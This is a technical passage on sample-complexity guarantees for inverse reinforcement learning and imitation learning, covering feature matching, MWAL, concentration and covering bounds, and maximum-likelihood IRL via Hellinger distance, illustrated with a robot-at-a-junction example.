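At the junction, the demonstrator's expected totals for street and path are (8.2, 1.8). Suppose the learner knows them exactly and starts with the policy that always presses right, whose totals are (1, 9). The weights are then (7.2, −7.2), and the optimal policy for them always presses left, with totals (9, 1). The demonstrator's totals lie on the line between these two points, so the algorithm stops after one round. It outputs a mixture that always presses left in 90% of episodes and always presses right in the other 10%.

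Progress is slower with more features. The optimal policy for $w$ always lies at least as far along the direction $w$ as the demonstrator does, but it can also lie up to $\sqrt k/(1-\gamma)$ off to the side, which is the diagonal of the box that contains all feature expectations. Even in that worst case, the projection multiplies $t^2$ by at most $k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2t^2)$. From this, Abbeel and Ng derive a limit on the number of rounds of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$. For 64 features, $\gamma=0.9$ and a final distance of 0.5, their inequality gives a limit of about 260,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a full decision problem, while their driving experiment used 30 rounds.

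The proof is simplest when some mixture of policies can reach $\hat\phi_E$, but sometimes none can. In 37% of datasets of five demonstrations at the junction, the robot reaches the street every time, so $\hat\phi_E$ is (10, 0). No policy can achieve that average, because the steering slips. The nearest achievable point is (9, 1), which is 1.41 away, so an algorithm set to stop within a distance of 1 would never stop. Abbeel and Ng handle such cases by proving convergence to a small ball around $\hat\phi_E$ that touches the achievable set.

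### From bounded totals to a number of trajectories

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total along a trajectory lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent draws from a range of width $R$ differs from the true mean by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\tau^2/R^2}$. With $R = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the probability of an error above $\tau$ for one feature is at most $2e^{-2n(1-\gamma)^2\tau^2}$.

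The union bound extends this to all $k$ features. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, here $2ke^{-2n(1-\gamma)^2\tau^2}$. The features need not be independent of one another, which is fortunate, since a robot on the street is never on the path. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ shows that every feature average is within $\tau$ of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

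$$n \ge \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)^2\tau^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Abbeel and Ng now split the allowance $\varepsilon$ in half, one half for sampling error and the other for stopping the algorithm early. They measure both in Euclidean distance. If each of $k$ coordinates is off by $\tau$, the Euclidean error is $\sqrt k\,\tau$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon/2$ requires $\tau=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. Substituting gives the theorem quoted earlier:

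$$n \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The learned policy's feature expectations are then within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the imitation gap is at most $\|w^*\|_2\,\varepsilon$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ because $\|w^*\|_2\le\|w^*\|_1\le 1$.

### Removing the factor k

The number of features $k$ appears twice in this bound. If it appeared only inside the logarithm, 64 features would need only about twice as many demonstrations as one feature. The factor $k$ in front makes the bound large, and it comes entirely from the conversion to Euclidean distance.

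The assumption $\|w^*\|_1\le1$ makes that conversion unnecessary. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1, a weighted sum of errors cannot exceed the largest single error:

$$|w\cdot(\hat\phi_E-\phi_E)| \le \|w\|_1\,\max_i|\hat\phi_{E,i}-\phi_{E,i}|.$$

Setting $\tau=\varepsilon/2$ is therefore enough, which gives $n\ge\frac{2}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$. Syed and Schapire's 2007 theorem for their multiplicative-weights algorithm (MWAL) has the same form, with a smaller tolerance $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\varepsilon$. After corresponding with Abbeel, they believed that the improved bound also holds for the projection algorithm. The argument works for that algorithm whenever some mixture can match $\hat\phi_E$. Otherwise, the achievable point nearest in Euclidean distance may be far off in one coordinate, and the learner should minimise the largest coordinate error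 instead.

With $\gamma=0.9$, discounted totals run up to 10. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bounds require these numbers of trajectories:

| Features | Euclidean distance | Largest coordinate error | MWAL with $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9,200 | 1,200 | 10,400 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 1,600 | 14,000 |
| 512 | 1,017,000 | 2,000 | 17,900 |

The last column is nine times the one before it because MWAL's guarantee bounds the total error by $3\varepsilon'$. So $\varepsilon'$ must be a third of the allowed error, and the number of demonstrations scales as $1/\varepsilon'^2$. The sampling error enters the saddle-point argument twice, and the third $\varepsilon'$ can cover the error from playing only finitely many rounds. With only 8 features, the factor of nine is larger than the factor $k$ that it replaces.

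### MWAL and its error budget

MWAL needs no quadratic program or projection. Its rule, as described earlier, shifts weight towards the features on which the latest policy $\pi$ lags behind the demonstrator. To do this, it gives each feature a score between 0 and 1:

$$G_i = \tfrac14\big[(1-\gamma)(\phi_i(\pi)-\hat\phi_{E,i})+2\big].$$

All weights start at 1. After each of the $T$ rounds, the algorithm multiplies the weight of feature $i$ by $b^{G_i}$, where $b=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, and rescales the weights to sum to 1 for the next reward.

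The theorem requires $T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}$. For 64 features and $\varepsilon'=1/3$, this is about 16,800 rounds, and $b$ is 0.978, so no weight falls by more than about 2% in a round before rescaling. The extra rounds take more computing time but no more demonstrations, because every round reuses the same $\hat\phi_E$.

MWAL's other error terms increase the number of demonstrations needed because they use up part of the allowance. Suppose the planner loses $\varepsilon_P=0.05$, the algorithm computes each policy's feature expectations to within $\varepsilon_F=0.05$, and truncating the demonstrations adds $\varepsilon_H=0.05$, which takes demonstrations of 53 steps at $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose also that the best reward in the class misses the true one by $\varepsilon_R=0.01$ per step. In Syed and Schapire's accounting, these four errors take up 0.45 of an allowance of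 1. That leaves $\varepsilon'\approx0.18$ and raises the requirement from 14,000 trajectories to about 47,000. Nearly half of the 0.45 comes from the small misfit in the reward class.

MWAL requires knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both it and its negative. Syed and Schapire's version of this turns 64 features into 129 and increases the number of demonstrations required only from 14,100 to 15,400, but the learner then goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

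### What happened in the gridworld

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid. The agent could move in four directions, and each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. Each block had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

They used $\gamma=0.99$, so the total discounted reward could reach 100. The theorem again requires 100,000 trajectories for $\varepsilon=10$, and ten million for $\varepsilon=1$. They report that "only a few" trajectories brought performance close to the demonstrator's in the experiment. A rule that copied the demonstrator's action in cells it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. The algorithm needed even fewer when it was told in advance which blocks carried rewards, as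 expected from a bound that grows with $k$.

Part of the difference is that the theorem covers the worst-case reward and demonstrator, while the experiment used random sparse rewards and an optimal demonstrator. The scoring was also generous, because Abbeel and Ng plotted the best of the collected policies as judged by the true reward, which a learner doesn't have in practice. They suggest that a person could inspect the policies and choose one, or that the learner could use the mixture, for which the guarantee holds without a person choosing.

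In their driving simulator, the algorithm imitated five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration of each. A demonstrator who tried to hit other cars was in collision 11.7% of the time, and the learned policy 13.3%. The experiment had no true reward, so the imitation gap cannot be measured. Under the bound above, each demonstration would also count as a single sample, although its 1,200 time steps contain many separate encounters with traffic.

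### Using the demonstrator's actual variability

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a feature total. It allows for a demonstrator who collects the maximum in half of the episodes and nothing in the other half, and most demonstrators are steadier than that. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply a version of it for vectors in an appendix to their 2026 paper. Leaving out the entropy term, their bound on the imitation gap is

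$$2B_\theta\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4B_\phi\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

$B_\theta$ and $B_\phi$ are the largest Euclidean lengths of the weights and of a trajectory's feature totals, respectively. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals, and its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of their variances. At the junction, each total is 10 or 0, with variance 14.8, so the trace is 29.5.

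The number of features does not appear explicitly in the bound, and for some feature sets the bound does not depend on it at all. In a gridworld with one feature per block, the agent is always in exactly one block, so its feature totals over ten steps sum to 10. Their Euclidean length is therefore at most 10 and the trace at most 100, whether there are 64 blocks or 6,400. With $B_\theta=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires at most about 3,500 trajectories. For features of this kind, the factor $k$ in the 2004 bound is an artefact of the proof, even under the weaker assumption that the Euclidean length of the weights is at most 1.

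Even fewer trajectories are needed if the demonstrator's behavior varies less. If the variances sum to 1, about 400 trajectories are enough. Reducing the variance further saves little, because the second term alone requires about 300. This term accounts for trajectories that are too rare to affect the variance much but could still distort the average.

The first term still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the constant improves but the rate remains slow. The variance also includes the environment's randomness. For example, a demonstrator who always presses left at the junction still ends up on the path one time in ten. Because the variance is unknown before the demonstrator is observed, the formula is more useful for explaining why a small dataset was enough than for planning how many demonstrations to collect.

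### Reward classes without features

The union bound also works for a finite class of $N$ rewards without features. One can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each reward's total and add up the $N$ probabilities, so $\ln N$ replaces $\ln k$. Linear rewards with $\|w\|_1\le1$ are in effect a finite class, because a linear function over this set of weights is largest at one of its $2k$ corners. Each corner corresponds to a feature or its negative, so checking these $2k$ rewards is the same as checking all of them.

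An infinite class without such corners needs a covering number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, use the standard definition: $\mathcal N(\kappa)$ is the size of the smallest subset of the class such that every function in the class differs from some member of the subset by at most $\kappa$ everywhere. Suppose the sampling error is at most $\tau$ for every reward in this subset. Any other reward is within $\kappa$ per step of a reward in the subset, so its total changes by at most $H\kappa$, both in the data and in expectation. It follows that

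$$\Delta_n \le \tau + 2H\kappa.$$

The union bound now runs over $\mathcal N(\kappa)$ rewards. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces the second term but makes the subset larger.

For a class with $d$ parameters, the usual approach is to cover the parameters instead. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) does this for linear rewards, where a small change in the weights produces a proportionally small change in the reward. A ball of radius $B$ in $d$ dimensions can be covered with at most $(1+2B/\kappa)^d$ points, so the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to $d$ and only logarithmically as $\kappa$ shrinks. The paper also counts recorded steps instead of trajectories, and divides that count by a constant that is larger when successive steps take longer to become independent, so a long drive through changing traffic counts as many samples.

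This more general argument can require many more trajectories. For the 64 block features, with weights of Euclidean length at most 1, ten steps, $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.005$, the logarithm of the covering number is about 384. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 480,000 trajectories, compared with 3,500 for the variance bound. The union bound treats the errors of neighbouring rewards as unrelated, although they are almost identical. Using the variance helps here too, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* combines a covering number with the variance of the total reward. Covering arguments remain the standard tool for neural-network rewards, which have no simple corners to check.

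### One question, one answer

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a question and gives one answer, and the reward depends only on that pair. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies imitation in this setting, motivated by fine-tuning language models on expert answers. The learner knows a class of $N$ possible rewards that includes the true one, and sees questions with demonstrated answers but never a reward. Many answers may be correct, so the demonstrator's habits can be impossible to learn even when the task is easy. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, any policy is perfect, but no amount of data would show which answers the demonstrator prefers on unseen questions.

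When rewards are 0 or 1 and the demonstrator is always right, their algorithm is short enough to analyse in full. It starts by giving each reward a weight of 1. For each new question, it chooses the answer with the largest total weight of rewards that accept it. It then receives the demonstrator's answer, deletes every reward that rejects that answer, and doubles the weight of every remaining reward that rejects the learner's answer.

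The total weight never grows. The rewards under which only the learner's answer is correct weigh at least as much as those under which only the demonstrator's answer is correct, since otherwise the learner would have given the demonstrator's answer. Deleting the first group therefore removes at least as much weight as doubling the second adds. The true reward is never deleted, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes it weighs $2^M$, which cannot exceed the initial total $N$. With 1,000 candidate rewards, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it answers, even though it never finds out which answers were mistakes.

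To turn this into a policy, Joshi and colleagues run the algorithm once through the data and answer each new question with the policy from a randomly chosen round. With $n$ demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator, the gap is at most

$$\frac{16\ln N+12\ln(2/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $N=1000$, a gap of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 1,550 demonstrations. A softer version of the update handles imperfect demonstrators, at a higher price. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by up to 0.05, the same accuracy takes about 12,000 demonstrations, and with no assumption about its quality about 190,000. Treating each reward as a feature turns this problem into a linear one with $k=N$, and Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's theorem can be adapted to give the logarithm of $N$ there too, though only at the slow rate.

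Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner giving a single answer cannot avoid the slow rate when the demonstrator may be arbitrarily bad. Suppose only one of two answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. The learner then has to detect a small bias, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. A learner that may give two answers, and counts as right if either one is, can give both. With any number of answers above one, the learner gets the fast rate regardless of the demonstrator's quality. In the example with 1,000 rewards, allowing two answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed from 190,000 to about 400.

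These results assume that the class contains the true reward and that the learner can find the best-scoring answer among all possible answers. For reward models with a million 32-bit parameters, the logarithm of the class size is manageable, at most 32 million bits, but a direct implementation would store one weight per reward, or up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ weights. Joshi and colleagues leave open both a practical algorithm and a theory for continuous classes.

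The most restrictive assumption is that the problem has a single step. The learner's answer has no effect on which question comes next, so a mistake loses at most one reward. Joshi and colleagues extend their results to longer problems with deterministic transitions by treating a whole sequence of actions, such as the words in a text written by a language model, as one answer. This approach does not work when transitions are random, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that a learner that does not know the dynamics has no comparable guarantee in longer problems, even if its reward class contains only the true reward.

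## Bounds through the likelihood of the demonstrations

Matching feature totals uses each demonstration only through its sum. At the junction, that sum shows where the robot ended up and hides which button the demonstrator pressed, although the press is better evidence of the goal. Maximum-likelihood IRL uses the presses. It computes the soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$ for each reward $r$ in the class and picks the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable:

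$$\hat r \in \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ln \pi_{r,h}(a^i_h\mid s^i_h).$$

Let the class consist of rewards that assign $\theta$ to each step on the street, with $\beta\approx3.64$ as before. The likelihood is highest when the soft-optimal probability of pressing left, $1/(1+e^{-8\theta/\beta})$, equals the share of left presses in the data. With nine left presses in ten demonstrations, the maximum-likelihood estimate is $\theta=1$, the true value. With eight, it is $\theta\approx0.63$.

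The same reward also maximises the probability of the complete trajectories. That probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy, so they don't affect which reward maximises it, although the learner still needs them to compute $\pi_r$. Maximum-likelihood IRL therefore estimates a single distribution over the demonstrator's trajectories from $n$ independent draws. The steps within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way.

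### Three distances between trajectory distributions

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the trajectory distributions of two policies. Three measures of the distance between them recur in the proofs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_\tau|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)},$$

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2 = 2-2\sum_\tau\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}.$$

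Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the expected total rewards of two policies differ by at most $R$ times the total variation between their distributions over episodes. The squared Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 2 (some authors halve it), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit. The three quantities satisfy $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{Hel}^2\le2\,\mathrm{TV}$ and $\mathrm{Hel}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$.

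For the junction demonstrator, who presses left with probability 0.9, four learners compare as follows:

| Learner at the junction | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | KL from demonstrator | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.8 |
| Left 50% of the time | 0.40 | 0.211 | 0.368 | 3.2 |
| Always left | 0.10 | 0.103 | infinite | −0.8 |
| Always right | 0.90 | 1.37 | infinite | 7.2 |

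The 80% learner and the always-left learner have the same total variation, but the squared Hellinger distance is five times larger for the always-left learner. A single right press in the data rules out "always left", while telling 80% from 90% takes dozens of presses. The squared Hellinger distance measures how quickly data can separate two policies, so it is the natural quantity to bound with a likelihood argument. When two policies are close, it shrinks with the square of the difference in their action probabilities, whereas total variation shrinks in proportion to the difference.

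### The exponential-moment argument

Suppose the class contains $N$ rewards and the soft-optimal policy of one of them is the demonstrator's policy. Write $P_E$ for the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and $P_r$ for that of $\pi_r$. The log-likelihood ratio $\ln(P_r/P_E)$ can be arbitrarily large in size, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. The proof instead takes the square root of the ratio, whose average under the demonstrator is

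$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_E}\sqrt{\frac{P_r(\tau)}{P_E(\tau)}}=\sum_\tau\sqrt{P_r(\tau)P_E(\tau)}=1-\tfrac12\mathrm{Hel}^2(P_r,P_E).$$

Because the trajectories are independent, the product of these square roots over the $n$ demonstrations has expectation $(1-\tfrac12\mathrm{Hel}^2)^n\le e^{-n\mathrm{Hel}^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds its expectation by a factor of $N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/N$. A union bound over the class then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every reward at once,

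$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{P_r(\tau^i)}{P_E(\tau^i)}\;\le\;-\tfrac n2\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P_r,P_E)+\ln\frac N\delta.$$

For the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$, the left side is at least zero, because $\hat r$ makes the data at least as probable as the reward that reproduces the demonstrator. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P_{\hat r},P_E)\le\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states this bound for a finite class of policies. The bound applies to IRL because each reward contributes one policy to the class. With 1,000 rewards and $\delta=0.05$, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.1 after about 200 demonstrations, for trajectories of any length.

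The Markov step can be loose, as the junction example shows. Suppose the only candidates are a reward of 1 for the street and a reward of 1 for the path, whose soft-optimal policies press left with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The average square root of the likelihood ratio is $2\sqrt{0.09}=0.6$, so after five demonstrations the path reward is at least as likely as the street reward with probability at most $0.6^5$, or 7.8%. The exact probability is 0.9%, as found earlier for a learner that counts presses.

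### Infinite classes

An infinite class needs a cover, as it did for feature totals, but one that controls ratios of probabilities. A policy that gives an action probability 0.001 is close to one that gives it probability zero in the ordinary sense, yet a single such action in the data makes their log-likelihoods differ infinitely. Foster and colleagues therefore use a log-cover, a finite set of policies such that every $\pi$ in the class has a member $\pi'$ with $\ln(\pi_h(a|s)/\pi'_h(a|s))\le\kappa$ for all states, actions and steps. Over a trajectory these differences add up to at most $H\kappa$, so a trajectory-level precision of $\epsilon$ requires $\kappa=\epsilon/H$. With $\mathcal N_{\log}(\kappa)$ for the size of the smallest log-cover, Foster and colleagues prove that, for any $\epsilon>0$,

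$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E)\le\frac{6\ln\!\big(2\,\mathcal N_{\log}(\epsilon/H)/\delta\big)}{n}+4\epsilon+2\min_{\pi}\ln\!\big(1+\chi^2(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi)\big).$$

The last term is zero if the class contains the demonstrator's policy. Stopping the optimiser when the average log-likelihood per trajectory is $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ below its maximum adds another $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$.

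Soft-optimal policies suit this kind of cover because they give every action positive probability. For rewards linear in $d$ features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that moving the weights by a distance $\rho$ changes the log-probability of any trajectory by at most $\rho B_A/\beta$, where $B_A$ bounds how far a trajectory's actions can shift the expected feature totals, summed over its steps. $B_A$ is at most $2HB_\phi$, and at most $2B_\phi$ if the dynamics are deterministic. An ordinary cover of the weights is therefore also a log-cover, and the squared Hellinger distance is of order $d/n$ times the logarithm of $B_\theta B_A n/(\beta d)$, with the horizon and the temperature appearing only inside the logarithm.

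The constants are still large. For 64 block features, ten steps, weights of length at most 1 and $\beta=1$, their version of the bound requires about 34,000 trajectories to guarantee a squared Hellinger distance below 0.1.

### When no reward reproduces the demonstrator

The $\chi^2$ term accounts for misspecification. When no policy in the class matches the demonstrator exactly, the proof compares $\hat\pi$ with the best policy in the class, and a second use of Markov's inequality bounds how much less likely the data are under that policy than under the demonstrator's. This bound depends on $1+\chi^2(P_E\|P_\pi)$, the average of $P_E/P_\pi$ over the demonstrator's trajectories.

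The misspecification term can be very large even when the mismatch is harmless. In the earlier example, the junction demonstrator also favours left on the street, here nine times in ten. Every soft-optimal policy in the class chooses left and right with equal probability there, and over ten steps the misspecification term comes to 9.5, although the squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2. Even the actual distance for the best policy in the class is 1.1. Maximum likelihood still finds $\theta=1$ with enough data, since the presses on the street don't affect the estimate, and the imitation gap goes to zero. The feature-matching guarantee covers this case because the true reward is in the class.

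Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the $\chi^2$ term with a multiple of the KL divergence to the best policy in the class. Their version adds a term of order $1/n$ that grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio $P_E/P_\pi$, which can be infinite. In the example the KL divergence is 3.0, so their bound is vacuous too.

Maximum-likelihood IRL is also misspecified when the demonstrator is deterministic, since no soft-optimal policy gives any action probability 1. If the best policy in the class matches the demonstrated action with probability 0.99 at each step, the misspecification term is 0.22 over 11 steps and 20 over 1,000. The term stays near $1/n$ only if the policy's probability of choosing a different action is about $1/(nH)$ at each step. When the demonstrated action is better than the alternatives by at least $g$, this probability is of order $e^{-g/\beta}$, so a temperature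 $\beta$ of about $g/\ln(nH)$ is low enough. The temperature therefore has to fall as data accumulate, but only logarithmically.

### From Hellinger distance to imitation gap

Since the gap is at most $R$ times the total variation, it is also at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{Hel}^2}$, which already gives a slow rate. If the demonstrator is deterministic, Foster and colleagues remove the square root:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le 4R\cdot\mathrm{Hel}^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_E).$$

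The proof uses the probability $\rho(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$ that, while $\pi$ acts, $\pi'$ would have chosen a different action at least once in the episode.

1. The gap is at most $R\,\rho(\pi_E\,\|\,\hat\pi)$. Episodes without a disagreement are equally likely under either policy and earn the same, and any other episode costs at most $R$.
2. The two policies can swap roles, so $\rho(\pi_E\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\rho(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$. An episode on which both choose the same actions has a probability that contains the factor $\pi_E(a|s)\,\hat\pi(a|s)$ at every step, whichever of them is acting.
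3. If $\hat\pi$ departs from a deterministic demonstrator, it produces a trajectory that $P_E$ gives probability zero. Each such trajectory adds its full probability under $\hat\pi$ to the squared Hellinger distance, so $\rho(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)\le\mathrm{Hel}^2$.

This argument gives a constant of 1, so the theorem's constant of 4 is not tight. For a class of $N$ policies that includes the demonstrator's, Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap is at most $8R\ln(2N/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 850 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, regardless of episode length.

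This is consistent with the earlier estimate that behaviour cloning with error rate $\varepsilon$ per step can lose $\varepsilon H^2$. The data limit the share $\rho$ of episodes that contain any error to roughly $\ln N/n$. A policy that errs throughout those episodes has $\varepsilon=\rho$, but it can lose at most $H$ in each, or $\varepsilon H$ overall. A policy that errs once in each of them can lose $\varepsilon H^2$, but its $\varepsilon$ is only $\rho/H$. The older analysis combined the first policy's error rate with the second policy's loss per error.

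### Stochastic demonstrators and the horizon

A soft-optimal demonstrator is stochastic, so for maximum-likelihood IRL the usual case is the harder one. Two copies of a stochastic policy disagree with each other, which makes $\rho$ useless. Instead, the proof starts from an inequality for any function $f$ of the trajectory, which follows from writing $P-Q$ as $(\sqrt P+\sqrt Q)(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

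$$\big|\mathbb E_P f-\mathbb E_Q f\big|\le\sqrt{2\big(\mathbb E_P f^2+\mathbb E_Q f^2\big)\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P,Q)}.$$

Let $f$ be the sum over the episode of $V^{\pi_E}_h(s_h)-Q^{\pi_E}_h(s_h,a_h)$, the amount each action falls short of the demonstrator's average. By the performance difference lemma, its mean under $\hat\pi$ is the imitation gap. Under the demonstrator its mean is zero, and its variance is

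$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E^{\pi_E}\Big[\big(Q^{\pi_E}_h(s_h,a_h)-V^{\pi_E}_h(s_h)\big)^2\Big].$$

Under $\hat\pi$ the sum could grow with $H$, so Foster and colleagues stop it once it exceeds a multiple of $R$, up to a logarithm, which rarely happens. Their theorem, for $R\ge1$ and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and $1/e$, is

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{6\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Hel}^2}+O\big(R\ln(R/\epsilon)\big)\,\mathrm{Hel}^2+\epsilon.$$

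Since $\mathrm{Hel}^2$ shrinks like $1/n$, the first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. It disappears when the demonstrator is deterministic, because then $\sigma^2=0$.

At the junction, left is worth 9, right is worth 1 and the average is 8.2, so $\sigma^2=0.9\times0.8^2+0.1\times7.2^2=5.76$. For the learner that presses left 80% of the time, the first term is 0.83 and the true gap is 0.8. The return itself deviates at the slow rate here. The share of left presses in $n$ demonstrations typically differs from 0.9 by $0.3/\sqrt n$, and each unit of error in that probability changes the return by 8, so the return typically deviates by $2.4/\sqrt n$, which equals $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

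The steering slips account for the rest of the variance of 14.8 found earlier for the demonstrator's total reward. Feature matching is affected by both sources of randomness, while the likelihood bound depends only on the demonstrator's own randomness.

The horizon now enters in two ways, through the range of total reward $R$ and through the size of the class. Foster and colleagues' bounds, without constants and logarithms of $n$, are these, where $N_1$ is the number of candidate policies at a single step:

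| Total reward per episode | Deterministic, parameters shared across steps | Deterministic, separate policy at each step | Stochastic, parameters shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | $\ln N/n$ | $H\ln N_1/n$ | $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ |
| Up to $H$ | $H\ln N/n$ | $H^2\ln N_1/n$ | $H\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ |

A reward class with few parameters falls in the shared columns even though its soft-optimal policies change from step to step, because one set of weights determines them all. The factor $H$ in the lower right cell drops to $\sqrt H$ if no single action changes the expected remaining reward by more than a constant. (Lower bounds in the same paper show that several of these rates are the best possible.)

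Foster and colleagues also tested the dependence on $H$ by cloning trained neural networks, with total rewards scaled to be the same at every horizon. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the gap in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing open brackets in the right order. In the bracket task, the demonstrator's network also became more complex with length, as measured by the size of its weights, so a larger class was needed to contain it.

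When actions are continuous, the theorem can give no information even if the learner behaves almost exactly like the demonstrator. If a deterministic demonstrator steers at 10 degrees and the learner at 10.01, the car drives almost identically, but their trajectories never coincide, so the squared Hellinger distance is 2, its maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound from matching rewards can remain informative when the one based on Hellinger distance is not.

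### When maximum likelihood and min-max IRL coincide

Maximum likelihood and entropy-regularised min-max IRL look like different ways to choose a reward. Their losses differ only by a term for luck in the transitions. For a soft-optimal policy, $-\beta\ln\pi_h(a_h|s_h)$ equals $V_h(s_h)-Q_h(s_h,a_h)$, and $Q_h(s_h,a_h)$ is the reward plus the expected value of the next state. Summing over an episode and cancelling the intermediate values gives

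$$\underbrace{J^*_\beta(r)-\frac1n\sum_{i,h}r_h(s^i_h,a^i_h)}_{\text{min-max loss}}+\frac1n\sum_{i,h}\xi^i_h=\underbrace{-\frac\beta n\sum_{i,h}\ln\pi_{r,h}(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)}_{\beta\,\times\,\text{negative log-likelihood}},$$

where $J^*_\beta(r)$ is the best achievable score with the entropy bonus and

$$\xi_h=V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s_h,a_h\big]$$

is how much better the next state turned out than expected. A term $\xi_0$ does the same for the starting state.

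Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive their equivalence theorem from this identity. The residuals have mean zero, so with unlimited data the two methods choose the same reward, up to potential shaping. With finite data they agree if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, because every residual is then zero, but otherwise they can disagree.

Suppose that in ten demonstrations at the junction the demonstrator presses left nine times, two of those presses slip, and the single right press leads to the path, so the robot reaches the street seven times. Maximum likelihood returns $\theta=1$ and a policy that presses left 90% of the time. Min-max IRL matches the average of seven steps on the street, so it returns $\theta=0.5$ and a policy that presses left 75% of the time. The residuals account for the difference. A left press contributes $\theta$ if it reaches the street and $-9\theta$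 if it slips, and a right press that reaches the path contributes $-\theta$, so the average is $-1.2\theta$. Because the slips add noise to its estimate, min-max IRL needs about 2.6 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy in large samples.

The min-max loss, however, is always convex in the reward, whereas the negative log-likelihood may not be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step example in which the demonstrator passes up a sure route to state $y$, takes a gamble between $x$ and $y$, lands in $y$ and collects a reward there. A high reward in $y$ makes the last action more likely but the gamble less likely, because the sure route also leads to $y$. For the rewards $(2,4)$ and $(-4,2)$ in states $x$ and $y$, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 and 1.48, but at their midpoint it is 1.64. An algorithm that improves the reward step by step may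 therefore stop at a poor one. Whether an efficient algorithm for maximum-likelihood IRL exists under random transitions is an open question.

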